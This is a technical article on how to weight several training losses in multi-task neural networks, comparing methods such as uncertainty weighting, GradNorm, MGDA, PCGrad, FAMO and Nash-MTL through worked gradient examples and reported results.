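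Testing weights on a smaller network can save computation. Royer and colleagues trained pairs of tasks and image collections at several network sizes and found that the ranking of the weights changed little with size, though the best values shifted somewhat. For CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs) and STL-10 (5,000), narrow networks did best when STL-10 supplied 30–40% of the training examples, and wider ones when it supplied 10–30%. Two common rules of thumb, equal shares and shares in proportion to collection size, would have given 50% and 9%. A search on a small network therefore gives a good starting range for a large one, but not necessarily the best value.

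For more than two objectives, Royer and colleagues used population-based training. It works like this:

1. Several networks train at once, each with different weights.
2. Every few epochs, the worst networks stop and copy the parameters and weights of the best ones.
3. The copied weights change slightly at random, and training continues.
4. At the end, a new network trains on all the data, following the weights that the winning network used over time.

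With 12 networks that each train on 70% of the data, this takes about as much compute as 9.4 ordinary runs, however many objectives there are.

DomainNet is a collection of about 410,000 training pictures in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. On this collection, searching for weights raised the smallest network's average accuracy from 46.8% with equal weights to 48.0%, but raised the largest network's only from 51.5% to 51.8%. This fits the idea that weights matter less as capacity grows. Not every style improved along with the average. In the smallest network, accuracy on photographs rose by 4.8 points while accuracy on infographics fell by 1.0. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the search did no better than equal weights.

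The winning loss weights change during training, so they form a schedule. Retraining with only the final loss weights usually gave slightly worse results than following the whole schedule.

Yang and colleagues' method, AutoScale, estimates static weights within a single run. It is based on a comparison of 19 sets of static weights, in which the better sets tended to produce weighted gradients of similar length and a low condition number. The condition number is 1 when the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and it grows when one is much longer or when they lie almost along the same line. For the gradients (10, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, it is about 12.5 with equal weights and 2 when the class weight is 0.1.

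AutoScale starts with equal weights. For the first 20% of training, it collects the gradients over windows of 50 steps, finds the weights that would have given the lowest condition number, and uses them in the next window. It then averages the weights from the last ten windows and keeps that average for the remaining 80%. The table shows the average change in performance compared with separate networks:

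| Dataset | Equal weights | Best of 20 searched sets | AutoScale, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (CityScapes) | −10.6% | +1.4% | +0.03% |
| Indoor scenes (NYUv2) | −1.0% | +6.7% | +5.7% |
| Driving data (NuScenes) | −1.1% | +0.4% | +0.4% |

The search did slightly better on the two smaller datasets and about as well on the driving data, but it took 20 runs. Part of its lead may be luck, since its result is the best of those runs. AutoScale's steps took 18% to 52% longer on average than steps with fixed weights, but it still needs far less compute than a search. The method relies on the first fifth of training being a good guide to the rest. This assumption held well enough on these three datasets, which had only two or three objectives each.

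### Weights that follow a schedule

Large language models are a well-documented example of a weight schedule. Their main objective is to predict the next token, but many also learn to predict tokens further ahead, called multi-token prediction. This can make them better at mathematics and code, and it speeds up text generation because the model can draft several tokens and then check them together.

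DeepSeek used this extra objective to train a model with 671 billion parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the extra loss had a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. The next-token loss had a weight of 1, so the extra loss fell from 23% of the total weight to 9%. The learning rate also began to fall at 10 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the same two weights for models trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek again lowered the weight when the learning rate started to fall.

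These are engineering choices, not controlled tests of a schedule against a constant weight. Teoh (2026) offers a possible explanation in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*. He trained 332-million-parameter models with static weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the extra loss. Lower weights improved next-token prediction but worsened predictions further ahead. Reducing the weight late in training may therefore keep some of the benefit of the extra objective while letting the model finish training with more focus on its main one.

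The extra objective can be useful even when it worsens the main loss. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, giving it a weight of 1 raised perplexity, a measure of next-token error, from 10.57 to 10.89. But after further training on code, that model solved 40.9% of a set of programming problems within 64 tries, compared with 39.0% for the model trained without the extra objective.

Teoh then changed the gradient of the extra loss instead of its weight. This gradient has two parts. One pulls the model's early guess about a token towards the prediction it makes later, just before that token. The other comes from the gap between that later prediction and the actual token, which is partly due to chance. This noisier part made up about 80% of the extra gradient reaching the shared network, and a step along it tended to raise the next-token loss. Removing it lowered both losses at all four weights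 he had tried. A static or scheduled loss weight scales both parts equally, so it cannot remove only the noisier one.

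## Dynamic weights computed from the losses

Searching for good static weights can take dozens of training runs. Several methods avoid the search by recomputing the weights during a single run. They use only the loss values that training already produces, so they add almost no computation to each step. But a loss can be large because the labels are noisy, because the network has not learned the task yet, or because of the units it is measured in, and each cause calls for a different weight.

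### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods, uncertainty weighting, along with the street-scene experiments described earlier. They treat each label as the network's prediction plus random noise. If the noise in the depth labels follows a normal distribution with variance s, the negative logarithm of a label's probability is, apart from a constant, its squared error divided by 2s, plus ½ log s. Adding this up for two objectives gives the total loss

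L₁/(2s₁) + ½ log s₁ + L₂/(2s₂) + ½ log s₂

Gradient descent adjusts s₁ and s₂ along with the network's other parameters. Each loss has weight 1/(2s), so an objective with noisier labels counts for less. Without the logarithms, gradient descent would keep increasing every s, since that drives the total loss toward zero.

For a given loss L, the best s has a simple formula. The derivative of L/(2s) + ½ log s with respect to s is −L/(2s²) + 1/(2s), which is zero when s = L. The weight is then 1/(2L). Putting s = L back into the expression gives ½ + ½ log L, so the network in effect minimizes the sum of the logarithms of its losses. (Class labels need a slightly different formula, L/s + ½ log s, which rests on an approximation. The best s is then 2L, and the weight 1/s is again 1/(2L).)

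As a loss falls from 1 to 0.01, its weight rises from 0.5 to 50. Only proportional changes matter, so halving a loss from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as halving it from 1 to 0.5. Units also cancel out, because measuring depth in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the squared error by a million and divides its weight by a million.

Computing weights from the losses is useful when the losses have very different scales. *TRACE* (2026), a model for analysing heart recordings, combines a reconstruction loss between 0.02 and 0.05 with an alignment loss between 4 and 8. For losses of 0.03 and 6, the 1/(2L) rule gives weights of about 17 and 0.08, so the reconstruction loss gets 200 times the weight of the alignment loss.

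Kendall and colleagues tested the method on small street images with three objectives: classifying pixels, estimating depth and separating individual objects. The network scored 63.4% on pixel classes, against 59.4% for a network trained on that task alone, 50.1% for equal weights and 62.8% for the best static weights they found. It also beat all three on depth. They suggest that learned weights can beat a grid search because a grid covers only a limited number of values and learned weights can change during training.

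In their full-size model, the weights did change. The estimated noise for pixel classes fell from 0.60 after 500 steps to 0.075 at the end, which raised the pixel-class weight eightfold. The depth weight rose about fourfold, so the ratio of the pixel-class weight to the depth weight went from about 23 to 43. Because all the weights rose, the effective learning rate rose too, which the researchers offset by lowering the learning rate over time.

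The idea also extends to a continuous range of objectives. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data at many noise levels. *Fast and Stable Diffusion Planning through Variational Adaptive Weighting* (2025) treats each level as an objective and learns a function that gives s for every level. Searching for a separate static weight for every one would be impossible.

### When a large loss does not mean noise

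Uncertainty weighting treats a large loss as a sign of noise and gives it a low weight. This is appropriate if the labels are noisy, and it also corrects for a loss that is large only because of its units. But if the loss is large because the task is hard or the network has barely started to learn it, the low weight slows learning further.

*Parameter-Efficient Subspace Decoupling ViT for Mitigating Multi-Task Negative Transfer in Histological Scoring* (2026) describes a model that grades three signs of liver disease in tissue images. The paper's reason for using uncertainty weighting is that the three tasks differ in label noise, class imbalance and difficulty. However, the method has only one number per task, s, to account for all three differences. A low weight suits a task with unreliable labels, but a difficult task with reliable labels may need a high one.

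Minimizing the sum of the logarithms of the losses can give uneven results across tasks. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *FAMO*, trained networks to predict 11 properties of molecules with errors on very different scales. The network that minimized this sum directly had an error of 55.3 on one measure of energy, slightly better than the 58.8 of a network trained on that property alone. But its error on the dipole moment, which describes how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule, was 0.31, compared with 0.07 for a separate network and 0.11 for a network trained with equal weights. A plausible explanation is that the energy losses fell quickly and so gained weight, leaving the dipole moment with too little. On average, the network's results were still much better than with equal weights, at 78% worse than separate networks rather than 178% worse.

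### Problems with learning the noise

Kirchdorfer, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Uncertainty Weighting for Multi-Task Learning*, examined what goes wrong with uncertainty weights in practice. Some of their objections are statistical:

- The derivation requires every loss to be the negative logarithm of a probability. Cosine loss, a common choice for surface orientation, does not correspond naturally to any probability distribution.
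- Each task has a single noise level, although a traffic sign is easier to identify in sunshine than in fog.
- The learned s also absorbs the network's own ignorance. In a toy problem with known noise, the estimate was well off when the network was small or had little data.

They also found that the loss weights adapt slowly. They trained a network on indoor scenes twice, once with equal starting weights for all tasks and once starting from the final loss weights of an earlier run. The two sets of weights took about 100 epochs to converge, a quarter of the training time. By contrast, Kendall and colleagues had reported that their noise estimates converged within 100 steps from a wide range of starting values.

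The optimizer may explain the difference. Kendall and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0025. Kirchdorfer and colleagues used Adam, which moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. With their learning rate of 0.00005 and 318 steps per epoch, log s can move by only about 1.6 in 100 epochs, enough to change the weight by a factor of five.

Slow adaptation matters most when a loss starts on an unexpected scale. If s starts at 1 and the loss at 1,000, the weight is about a thousand times too large until s adjusts. In *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch*, Subedi (2026) multiplied the losses in an artificial problem by factors of up to 1,000. Uncertainty weighting should in theory cancel such factors, but its score fell from 0.780 to 0.769 at a factor of 10, 0.714 at 100 and 0.637 at 1,000.

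Subedi's alternative computes the average and spread of the log losses in each batch and keeps every log s within a limited distance of that average. It scored 0.777 without rescaling and 0.778 with rescaling by a factor of 1,000. But ordinary uncertainty weighting scored higher in tests that added noise or conflict between the tasks.

The weight also has no upper limit as a loss approaches zero, which is dangerous if the network is memorizing that objective's training data. The liver model caps the weight by keeping log s within a fixed range. *Semi-MoE* (2025), a model that outlines structures in tissue images, replaces the logarithm with an exponential penalty, e^σ, for stability, where σ is a learned number, and weights the loss by e^(−σ).

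This change also alters the balance between the losses. Minimizing L·e^(−σ) + e^σ over σ gives a weight of 1/√L, so when the loss falls from 1 to 0.01, the weight rises tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The units no longer cancel completely, because multiplying the loss by 1,000 divides the weight by only about 32.

### Dividing each loss by its own value

If the best s depends only on the loss, there is no need to learn it. Kirchdorfer and colleagues therefore compute the weight directly as 1/L, ignoring the factor of 2. The software must treat the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the weighted loss L/L would have zero gradient. With the divisor held constant, the gradient is g/L, the same as the gradient of log L.

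Dividing by the current loss makes every weighted loss exactly 1, even for an unusually difficult batch. A related method divides by a moving average of the loss instead. Suppose the average is 1 and the next batch has a loss of 2. If the new average combines 90% of the old one with 10% of the new loss, it becomes 1.1, and the weighted loss is about 1.8. The difficult batch still counts for more than usual, but if the loss stays at a new scale, the average gradually adjusts and the weighted loss returns to about 1.

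Kirchdorfer and colleagues also tried a version with one adjustable setting, a temperature T:

wᵢ = exp(1/(LᵢT)) / Σ exp(1/(LⱼT))

This formula is a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one gives almost all the weight to the smallest loss. For example, with a made-up depth loss of 0.0125, a made-up class loss of 0.5 and a temperature of 20, depth gets 98% of the weight. The best static weights found for street scenes also gave depth 98%, and 20 was the best temperature found there with the same network.

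The table shows the average change in performance compared with separate networks. SegNet and the ResNets are standard image networks.

| Dataset and network | Learned noise | 1/L | Softmax of 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes, SegNet | +0.3% | 0.0% | +2.3% |
| Indoor scenes, ResNet-50 | +7.2% | +9.1% | +9.8% |
| Indoor scenes, ResNet-101 | +10.4% | +11.9% | +12.3% |
| Street scenes, SegNet | −9.0% | −5.5% | −4.4% |
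| Street scenes, ResNet-50 | −0.5% | −2.1% | −0.3% |
| Street scenes, ResNet-101 | −1.8% | −2.8% | −1.1% |
| Faces, 40 attributes, ResNet-18 | +0.1% | +0.6% | +4.0% |

The separate networks for both kinds of scene were SegNets, so some of the gain in the ResNet rows comes from the better network. Within rows, the simple 1/L rule beat the learned noise in four of seven cases, so learning s seems to add little. The softmax version did best in every row, but it had an extra setting to tune, and some of its leads are smaller than the variation between runs.

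The best temperature also varied widely, from 2 for indoor scenes to 100 for faces, partly because the weights in the softmax version depend on the units of the losses. Multiplying every loss by 1,000 brings all the exponents close to zero and makes the weights nearly equal. On indoor scenes, learning the temperature by gradient descent worked about as well as tuning it. On faces, the learned temperature reached only 13, and the network did 32% worse than separate networks.

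On faces, the softmax version was 3.7% better than separate networks with 256 images per batch but 13.7% worse with 32. The results for 1/L varied by only 1.9 percentage points across batch sizes. The softmax version probably did worse with small batches because the loss for a rare attribute can be close to zero by chance, and the exponential then gives that attribute nearly all the weight. Kirchdorfer and colleagues kept the learning rate and temperature the same for all batch sizes, which may have added to the effect.

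Scaling losses to a similar size is also common where the objectives have very different amounts of data. Nigam, Amara and colleagues (2026), in *D2ML*, trained a model on three stages of drug testing, with 21,228 molecules in the first stage, 1,273 in the second and 114 in the third. A version that normalized and weighted each stage's loss predicted second-stage results with a rank correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.34 for a version that did not. On 24 held-out molecules from the third stage, the correlations were 0.44 with balancing and 0.43 without. The researchers caution that they tuned the two versions separately and that the networks differ in design, so balancing alone may not explain the gap.

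### Weights based on how fast a loss falls

The methods above use the size of a loss. Dynamic weight averaging uses its rate of change. Liu, Johns and Davison (2018), in *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention*, proposed it on the idea that an objective whose loss is falling slowly needs more weight. For each objective, the method divides the average loss in the last epoch by the average loss in the epoch before:

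rᵢ = Lᵢ(t−1) / Lᵢ(t−2)

With K objectives and a temperature T, the weights for epoch t are

wᵢ = K exp(rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(rⱼ/T)

For the first two epochs, every r is set to 1, which gives equal weights. Suppose loss 1 then halves and loss 2 falls by a tenth, so r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.9. At a temperature of 2, which Liu, Johns and Davison found to work best, the exponentials are exp(0.25) = 1.284 and exp(0.45) = 1.568. Their sum is 2.852, so the weights are 2 × 1.284/2.852 = 0.90 and 2 × 1.568/2.852 = 1.10.

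These weights stay close to equal. Even if loss 1 fell to zero while loss 2 stayed the same, the weights would be 0.76 and 1.24. As all the losses level off, every ratio approaches 1 and the weights return towards equal.

Dynamic weight averaging therefore cannot correct for units. Changing metres to millimetres makes the depth loss larger but leaves the ratio r unchanged, so the weights do not offset the increase. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) points out that users must balance the sizes of the losses beforehand. In the molecule experiment, dynamic weight averaging did 175% worse than separate networks, compared with 178% for equal weights. On street scenes with SegNet, where depth needed 98% of the weight, Kirchdorfer and colleagues found it 70% worse than separate networks, compared with 60% for equal weights.

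Dynamic weight averaging can also give extra weight to an objective that has nothing left to learn. If label noise prevents a loss from going below 0.9, its ratio stays close to 1, and it gets more weight than objectives that are still improving. According to *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), most methods based on learning speed favour slow objectives, but one from 2018 gives zero weight to any objective whose loss rose at the previous step. Dynamic weight averaging would give that objective extra weight.

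Adding a constant to a loss also changes these weights, even though it doesn't change the gradient. Liu, Johns and Davison write their surface-orientation loss as a negative number that approaches −1 as predictions improve. If it goes from −0.5 to −0.9, the ratio is 1.8, as if the loss had nearly doubled. Adding 1 to the loss makes the values 0.5 and 0.1, and the ratio becomes 0.2. The 1/L rule also depends on the constant, and it requires positive losses.

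### Equal percentage progress

FAMO, the method that Liu, Feng and colleagues developed, aims to make all the losses fall by the same percentage at each step. An exact solution would need every objective's gradient. FAMO avoids this by watching how the losses respond to its weights:

1. Each objective has a score, which starts at zero. A softmax turns the scores into shares.
2. The weight of each objective is its share divided by its loss, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The network takes a step with these weights.
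3. FAMO compares the logarithm of each loss before and after the step. It lowers the scores of objectives that improved by a larger percentage and raises the others.
4. A small decay pulls all the scores back towards zero, so that old measurements gradually lose influence.

The table applies three rules to the earlier example, in which both losses start at 1 and one falls to 0.5 and the other to 0.9. For FAMO, the shares start equal and the scores change once, with an update rate of 1 and no decay.

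| Rule | Weight on loss 1 (now 0.5) | Weight on loss 2 (now 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/L | 64% | 36% |
| FAMO | 57% | 43% |
| Dynamic weight averaging | 45% | 55% |

The 1/L rule gives more weight to the objective that is improving quickly, while dynamic weight averaging gives more to the slow one. FAMO starts from 1/L and shifts some weight towards the slow one. If training converges, FAMO's scores return to zero and the gradients of the log losses cancel out. This is also the condition for a minimum of the summed log losses, so FAMO and minimising that sum differ mainly in how training reaches that point. In the molecule experiment, FAMO did 59% worse than separate networks on average, and the summed log losses did 78% worse.

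FAMO has trouble when a loss is close to zero, because a tiny absolute change is then a large percentage. One of the street-scene losses was near zero from the start, and the researchers used a decay ten times as strong on that dataset as on their others. FAMO also has trouble when label noise prevents a loss from falling, because it keeps raising that loss's score. The algorithm allows subtracting the lowest value the loss can reach, which would solve this, but that value is rarely known when the labels are noisy.

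Equal progress is also a common goal outside image recognition. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to cooperate while describing what they observe in a simple language. Their total loss combines two reinforcement learning losses and two language learning losses, which differ in size and learning speed. They gave each loss its own dynamic weight so that all four would improve at the same rate.

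### Random weights as a control

In *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2021) asked whether dynamic weights need to depend on any signal from training. At every step, they draw one random number per objective from a normal distribution and apply a softmax to get the weights. Draws of 1, 0 and −1, for example, give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Averaged over many steps, the weights are equal, so the method is equal weighting with extra noise in each update.

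On indoor scenes, random weights improved the results by 1.04% over equal weights, compared with 0.64% for uncertainty weighting and 0.63% for dynamic weight averaging. The researchers argue that the noise from random weights helps training escape sharp minima and reach flatter ones that do better on new data. They proved a version of this under simplifying assumptions.

The advantage of random weights over equal ones may depend on the training settings, because every method in that comparison used the same learning rate. Kirchdorfer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, also on indoor scenes. Compared with separate networks, random weights did 7.7% worse and equal weights 4.6% worse with SegNet. With ResNet-50, random weights did 6.6% better than separate networks and equal weights 7.1% better. Random weights may therefore be no better than equal ones, but they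 are a useful control. If a method gains about half a percent over equal weights and random weights gain as much, the gain is no evidence that the signal the method uses to set its weights is useful.

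## Dynamic weights computed from the gradients

An objective's effect on the shared parameters depends on its gradient, which can be small when the loss is large or large when the loss is small. Several methods therefore set the weights from the gradients. The earlier pair, with class gradient g₁ = (10, 0) and depth gradient g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), shows how these methods differ. Minimizing the plain sum lowers the class loss but raises the depth loss. Both losses fall only if the class weight is between 0.06 and 0.167 times the depth weight.

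### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, proposed a method that gives objectives similar gradient norms, with extra length for those that are behind. At each training step, it works like this:

1. Measure the norm of each objective's weighted gradient and take the average.
2. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training, then divide the result by the average over all objectives. This number, r, is above 1 for an objective that has made less progress than average.
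3. Give each objective a target norm, which is the average norm times r^α. The setting α controls how strongly the method helps objectives that are behind.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the norms and their targets, and move the weights one gradient step to reduce that total. The targets count as constants here, because otherwise the weights could drift towards zero.
5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of objectives, which keeps them from changing the overall learning rate.

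At the start of training every r is 1. In the example the norms are 10 and 1, so both targets are 5.5. With a learning rate of 0.025 for the weights, one step of plain gradient descent changes them from 1 and 1 to 0.75 and 1.025, and rescaling makes them 0.85 and 1.15. If the gradients stayed the same, the weights would settle near 0.18 and 1.82, where both weighted gradients have a norm of about 1.8. The ratio of the first weight to the second is then 0.1, so both losses fall.

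Now suppose the class loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the depth loss to 60%, so r is 0.5 for the class loss and 1.5 for the depth loss. With α = 1.5, the value Chen and colleagues used for indoor scenes, the targets are 1.9 and 10.1, so the depth gradient should be about five times as long as the class gradient. A class weight of 0.02 and a depth weight of 1 would produce this ratio, but the combined gradient would be (−0.4, 0.8) and the class loss would rise by 4 per unit of step size. Because GradNorm adjusts the lengths of the gradients without accounting for the angle between them, it can reduce the weight of an objective whose loss has fallen faster so much that the loss rises.

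On indoor scenes, GradNorm had lower errors than equal weights on all three tasks. Chen and colleagues then trained a network with fixed weights taken from a GradNorm run, and it did slightly better than GradNorm on two of the three. Finding a good balance seems to have mattered more there than changing it during training. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification of Bird Species* (2026), Vali Zadeh and Tomforde found that GradNorm was competitive at recognizing call types in bird recordings when used with some networks, but did worse than other weighting methods at recognizing species.

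### MGDA

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, takes the angle between the gradients into account. If two gradients are drawn as arrows from the same point, any mixture αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, with α between 0 and 1, ends on the line segment between their tips. MGDA chooses the shortest mixture, the one that ends closest to the starting point. With three gradients the mixtures fill a triangle, and in general they fill a shape called the convex hull of the gradients.

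Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted the method to deep networks. For two objectives the best α has an exact formula:

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. In the example, g₂ − g₁ is (−10.6, 0.8). Its inner product with g₂ is 7 and its squared length is 113, so α is 0.062. The class gradient gets a weight of 0.062 and the depth gradient 0.938, which gives the update (0.057, 0.750). Both losses fall at the same rate, about 0.57 per unit of step size, because the update is perpendicular to the line between the gradients' tips and so has the same inner product with both gradients.

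There is no such formula for more than two objectives, so Sener and Koltun use an iterative solver that repeatedly applies the two-gradient formula. The solver needs only the inner products between the gradients, which for three objectives form a three-by-three table, however many parameters the network has.

MGDA's update is either zero or lowers every loss, provided the step is small enough. But training is slower, because the update is never longer than the shortest gradient. If the depth gradient shrank to a hundredth of its length, the update's length would be at most 0.01, and the class loss could hardly improve. In practice, the software rescales the gradients before applying MGDA. If it scales both to a length of 1, the update lies halfway between them, and the effective class weight is again 0.1 of the depth weight.

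MGDA also stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With gradients of (10, 0) and (−0.1, 0), their shortest weighted average is zero, even though a gradient descent step using their sum would greatly lower the total loss.

### PCGrad

Yu and colleagues, who described when conflicting gradients do harm, also proposed a remedy called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". If two gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each one the part that points against the other. The class gradient becomes

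g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (10, 0) + 6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (6.4, 4.8)

which is perpendicular to g₂. The depth gradient becomes

g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.06 × (10, 0) = (0, 0.8)

which is perpendicular to g₁. Their sum is (6.4, 5.6). Along this update the class loss falls by 64 and the depth loss by 0.64.

PCGrad seems to alter the gradients instead of the weights, but the two amount to the same thing. The projections only add multiples of the original gradients, so the update contains g₁ once plus 0.06 times, and g₂ once plus 6 times:

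1.06 × (10, 0) + 7 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (6.4, 5.6)

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) proved in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that, for any number of objectives, PCGrad multiplies each gradient gᵢ by 1 plus one extra term for every other objective j. That term is between 0 and ‖gⱼ‖/‖gᵢ‖, so most of the extra weight usually goes to objectives with short gradients. In the example, depth gains an extra weight of 6 out of a possible 10, and the class objective gains 0.06 out of a possible 0.1. Static weights of 0.15 for class and 1 for depth would give the same direction at this step.

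With three or more objectives, the result also depends on the order of the projections, which PCGrad chooses at random. Take the gradients a = (1, 0), b = (−1, 1) and c = (−1, 2). Projecting a away from b first gives (0.5, 0.5), which no longer conflicts with c, so b gains a weight of 0.5 and c gains none. Projecting a away from c first gives (0.8, 0.4), which still conflicts with b. Projecting this away from b gives (0.6, 0.6), so b and c each gain a weight of 0.2. PCGrad's weights are therefore partly random, like those of the random-weighting control.

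### CAGrad and Nash-MTL

CAGrad, or conflict-averse gradient descent, looks for the update that most improves the worst-off objective while staying within a set distance of the average gradient. That distance is a fraction c of the average gradient's length. In the example the average is (4.7, 0.4), which is 4.72 long and would raise the depth loss by 2.5. With c = 0.5 the update can be up to 2.36 from the average. CAGrad moves it that full distance along the depth gradient, which cuts the rise to 0.14. With c = 0.6 the depth loss falls by 0.33 and the class loss by 30. Because c is less than 1, the update can be zero only where the average gradient is zero, so CAGrad keeps moving at some points where MGDA stops.

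Nash-MTL treats the objectives as players who must agree on one update, and uses John Nash's solution from game theory, which maximizes the product of the players' gains. *Feed m Birds with One Scone* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a form in which each objective's weight must equal 1 divided by the inner product of its gradient with the update. In the example, the weights are 0.158 and 1.58, which give the update (0.63, 1.26) and lower the losses by 6.3 and 0.63. Multiplying a loss by 1,000 divides its weight by 1,000, so the units of the losses don't affect the update. With two objectives, the weighted gradients always have equal length, whatever the angle between them. The angles affect the balance only when there are three or more objectives.

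The table shows all five methods on the same pair of gradients:

| Method | Class weight | Depth weight | Ratio | Class loss falls by | Depth loss falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, α = 0, once settled | 0.18 | 1.82 | 0.10 | 7.3 | 0.73 |
| MGDA | 0.062 | 0.938 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| PCGrad | 1.06 | 7 | 0.15 | 64 | 0.64 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 0.15 | 30 | 0.33 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.16 | 1.58 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 0.63 |

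As before, only the ratio matters for the balance. All five ratios lie in the range where both losses fall.

The methods differ more when the gradients agree. If the depth gradient were (0.6, 0.8), PCGrad would not change the plain sum, and the class gradient would dominate the update. MGDA would give all the weight to depth, because the depth gradient is the shortest vector. GradNorm with α = 0 and Nash-MTL would keep a ratio of 0.1.

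In practice, methods of this kind often give tasks similar gradient norms. Guo and colleagues found that CAGrad and Nash-MTL brought the norms of all tasks to similar values on a dataset of everyday photographs. Static weights found by grid search did the same for most tasks.

### The cost of one gradient per objective

Training on a weighted sum needs only one gradient per step, which takes one backward pass through the network. MGDA, PCGrad, CAGrad and Nash-MTL need a separate gradient for each objective, which usually takes one backward pass per objective and enough memory to store all the gradients. Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than training on the plain sum when the objectives were to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces.

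GradNorm reduces computation by measuring gradients only at the last layer that the objectives share, and it added about 5% to training time on indoor scenes. Sener and Koltun use a similar shortcut for MGDA, computing gradients with respect to the encoder's output instead of its parameters. The length of a mixture of parameter gradients is at most the length of the same mixture of output gradients, times a factor that doesn't depend on the weights. They therefore choose the weights that make the output mixture shortest, then send that mixture through the encoder in a single backward pass. This saves little if the encoder's output is large, as it is in networks that make a prediction for every pixel.

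FAMO, described in the previous section, avoids separate gradients by inferring them from changes in the losses. MARIGOLD, the method that Chen, He and colleagues developed at Meta, does this with two nested problems (bilevel optimization). The inner problem is to train the network with the current loss weights. The outer problem is to choose the loss weights that, after the next training step, leave the worst-off objective as well off as possible. To find out which objective that is, MARIGOLD keeps a separate set of attention scores, one per objective. Each training step goes as follows:

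1. Nudge the loss weights by a small amount in a random direction.
2. Take a trial training step with the nudged weights and measure every loss afterwards.
3. Average the losses using the attention scores, then multiply the random direction by that average and divide it by the size of the nudge. Over many steps this estimates how the losses respond to the weights.
4. Change the loss weights to lower the attention-weighted loss, and raise the attention scores of the objectives that improved least.
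5. Take the real training step with the new loss weights.

This needs only the gradient of the weighted sum, however many objectives there are. An epoch on indoor scenes took 152 seconds, compared with 182 for FAMO and 375 for MGDA. The estimate in step 3 is noisy because it multiplies the random direction by the loss itself, not by the change in the loss. A nudge with no effect therefore still moves the weights, and these errors cancel only on average. Chen, He and colleagues do not establish how fast the method converges.

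They also tested MARIGOLD on a large model that ranks advertisements at Meta. The model learned to predict clicks and purchases and to copy a larger model. MARIGOLD adjusted the weight of the copying loss to minimize the click loss after each step. This improved the click-prediction metric by 0.08% compared with equal weights.

### What Adam does to the balance

Most of these methods pass their update to Adam instead of applying it directly. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients, called momentum, and one of their squares. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times the momentum, divided by the square root of the average square. With the usual settings, momentum keeps 90% of its old value at each step and the average square keeps 99.9%, so the average square reflects roughly the last thousand steps.

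This division can undo the balancing. Suppose the two gradients in the example never changed. Their plain sum is (9.4, 0.8), so the momentum and the square roots of the average squares both settle at those values, and dividing one by the other gives a step of (1, 1). PCGrad's update of (6.4, 5.6) also becomes (1, 1), as do all the others in the table. Along (1, 1) the class loss falls by 10 and the depth loss by 0.2, so Adam would have fixed the plain sum without any balancing method. Real gradients vary from batch to batch, so the cancellation is only partial, but Adam's rescaling may still change a balanced update considerably.

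*MAdam* (Liu, Saluja et al., 2026) identified two ways in which Adam interferes with dynamic weights. One is that Adam's running average of squared gradients still reflects old weights, so the effect of a weight depends on how recently it changed. Suppose only the depth loss affects a parameter, its unweighted gradient is a steady 1, and the depth weight jumps from 0.1 to 1. The weighted gradient grows tenfold at once, but the running average takes thousands of steps to catch up. The parameter's update is 3.1 times its old size after 100 steps and 1.25 times after 1,000, and it eventually returns to its old size.

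When a weight keeps changing, Adam's average of squared gradients blends the weight's past values. If a class weight alternates between 0.1 and 0.9, its squares are 0.01 and 0.81, and Adam uses something close to their average, 0.41, whichever weight is current. Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this for weights that vary independently of the gradients. That assumption suits weights computed from losses or chosen in advance, but not the weights of MGDA or PCGrad, which depend directly on the gradients. Liu and colleagues also switched the weights back and forth in a two-parameter problem. After each switch, Adam lagged, staying closer to the best point for the old weights.

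Adam's scaling can also make an update conflict with an objective it previously agreed with. PCGrad's update of (6.4, 5.6) lowers the depth loss by 0.64, because the change in the second parameter lowers it by 4.48 and the change in the first raises it by 3.84. Suppose recent gradients for the second parameter have been twice as large as those for the first, so that Adam divides the second parameter's update by twice as much. The update is then proportional to (6.4, 2.8), which raises the depth loss by 1.6. A 17% difference between the two divisors is enough to cancel the improvement.

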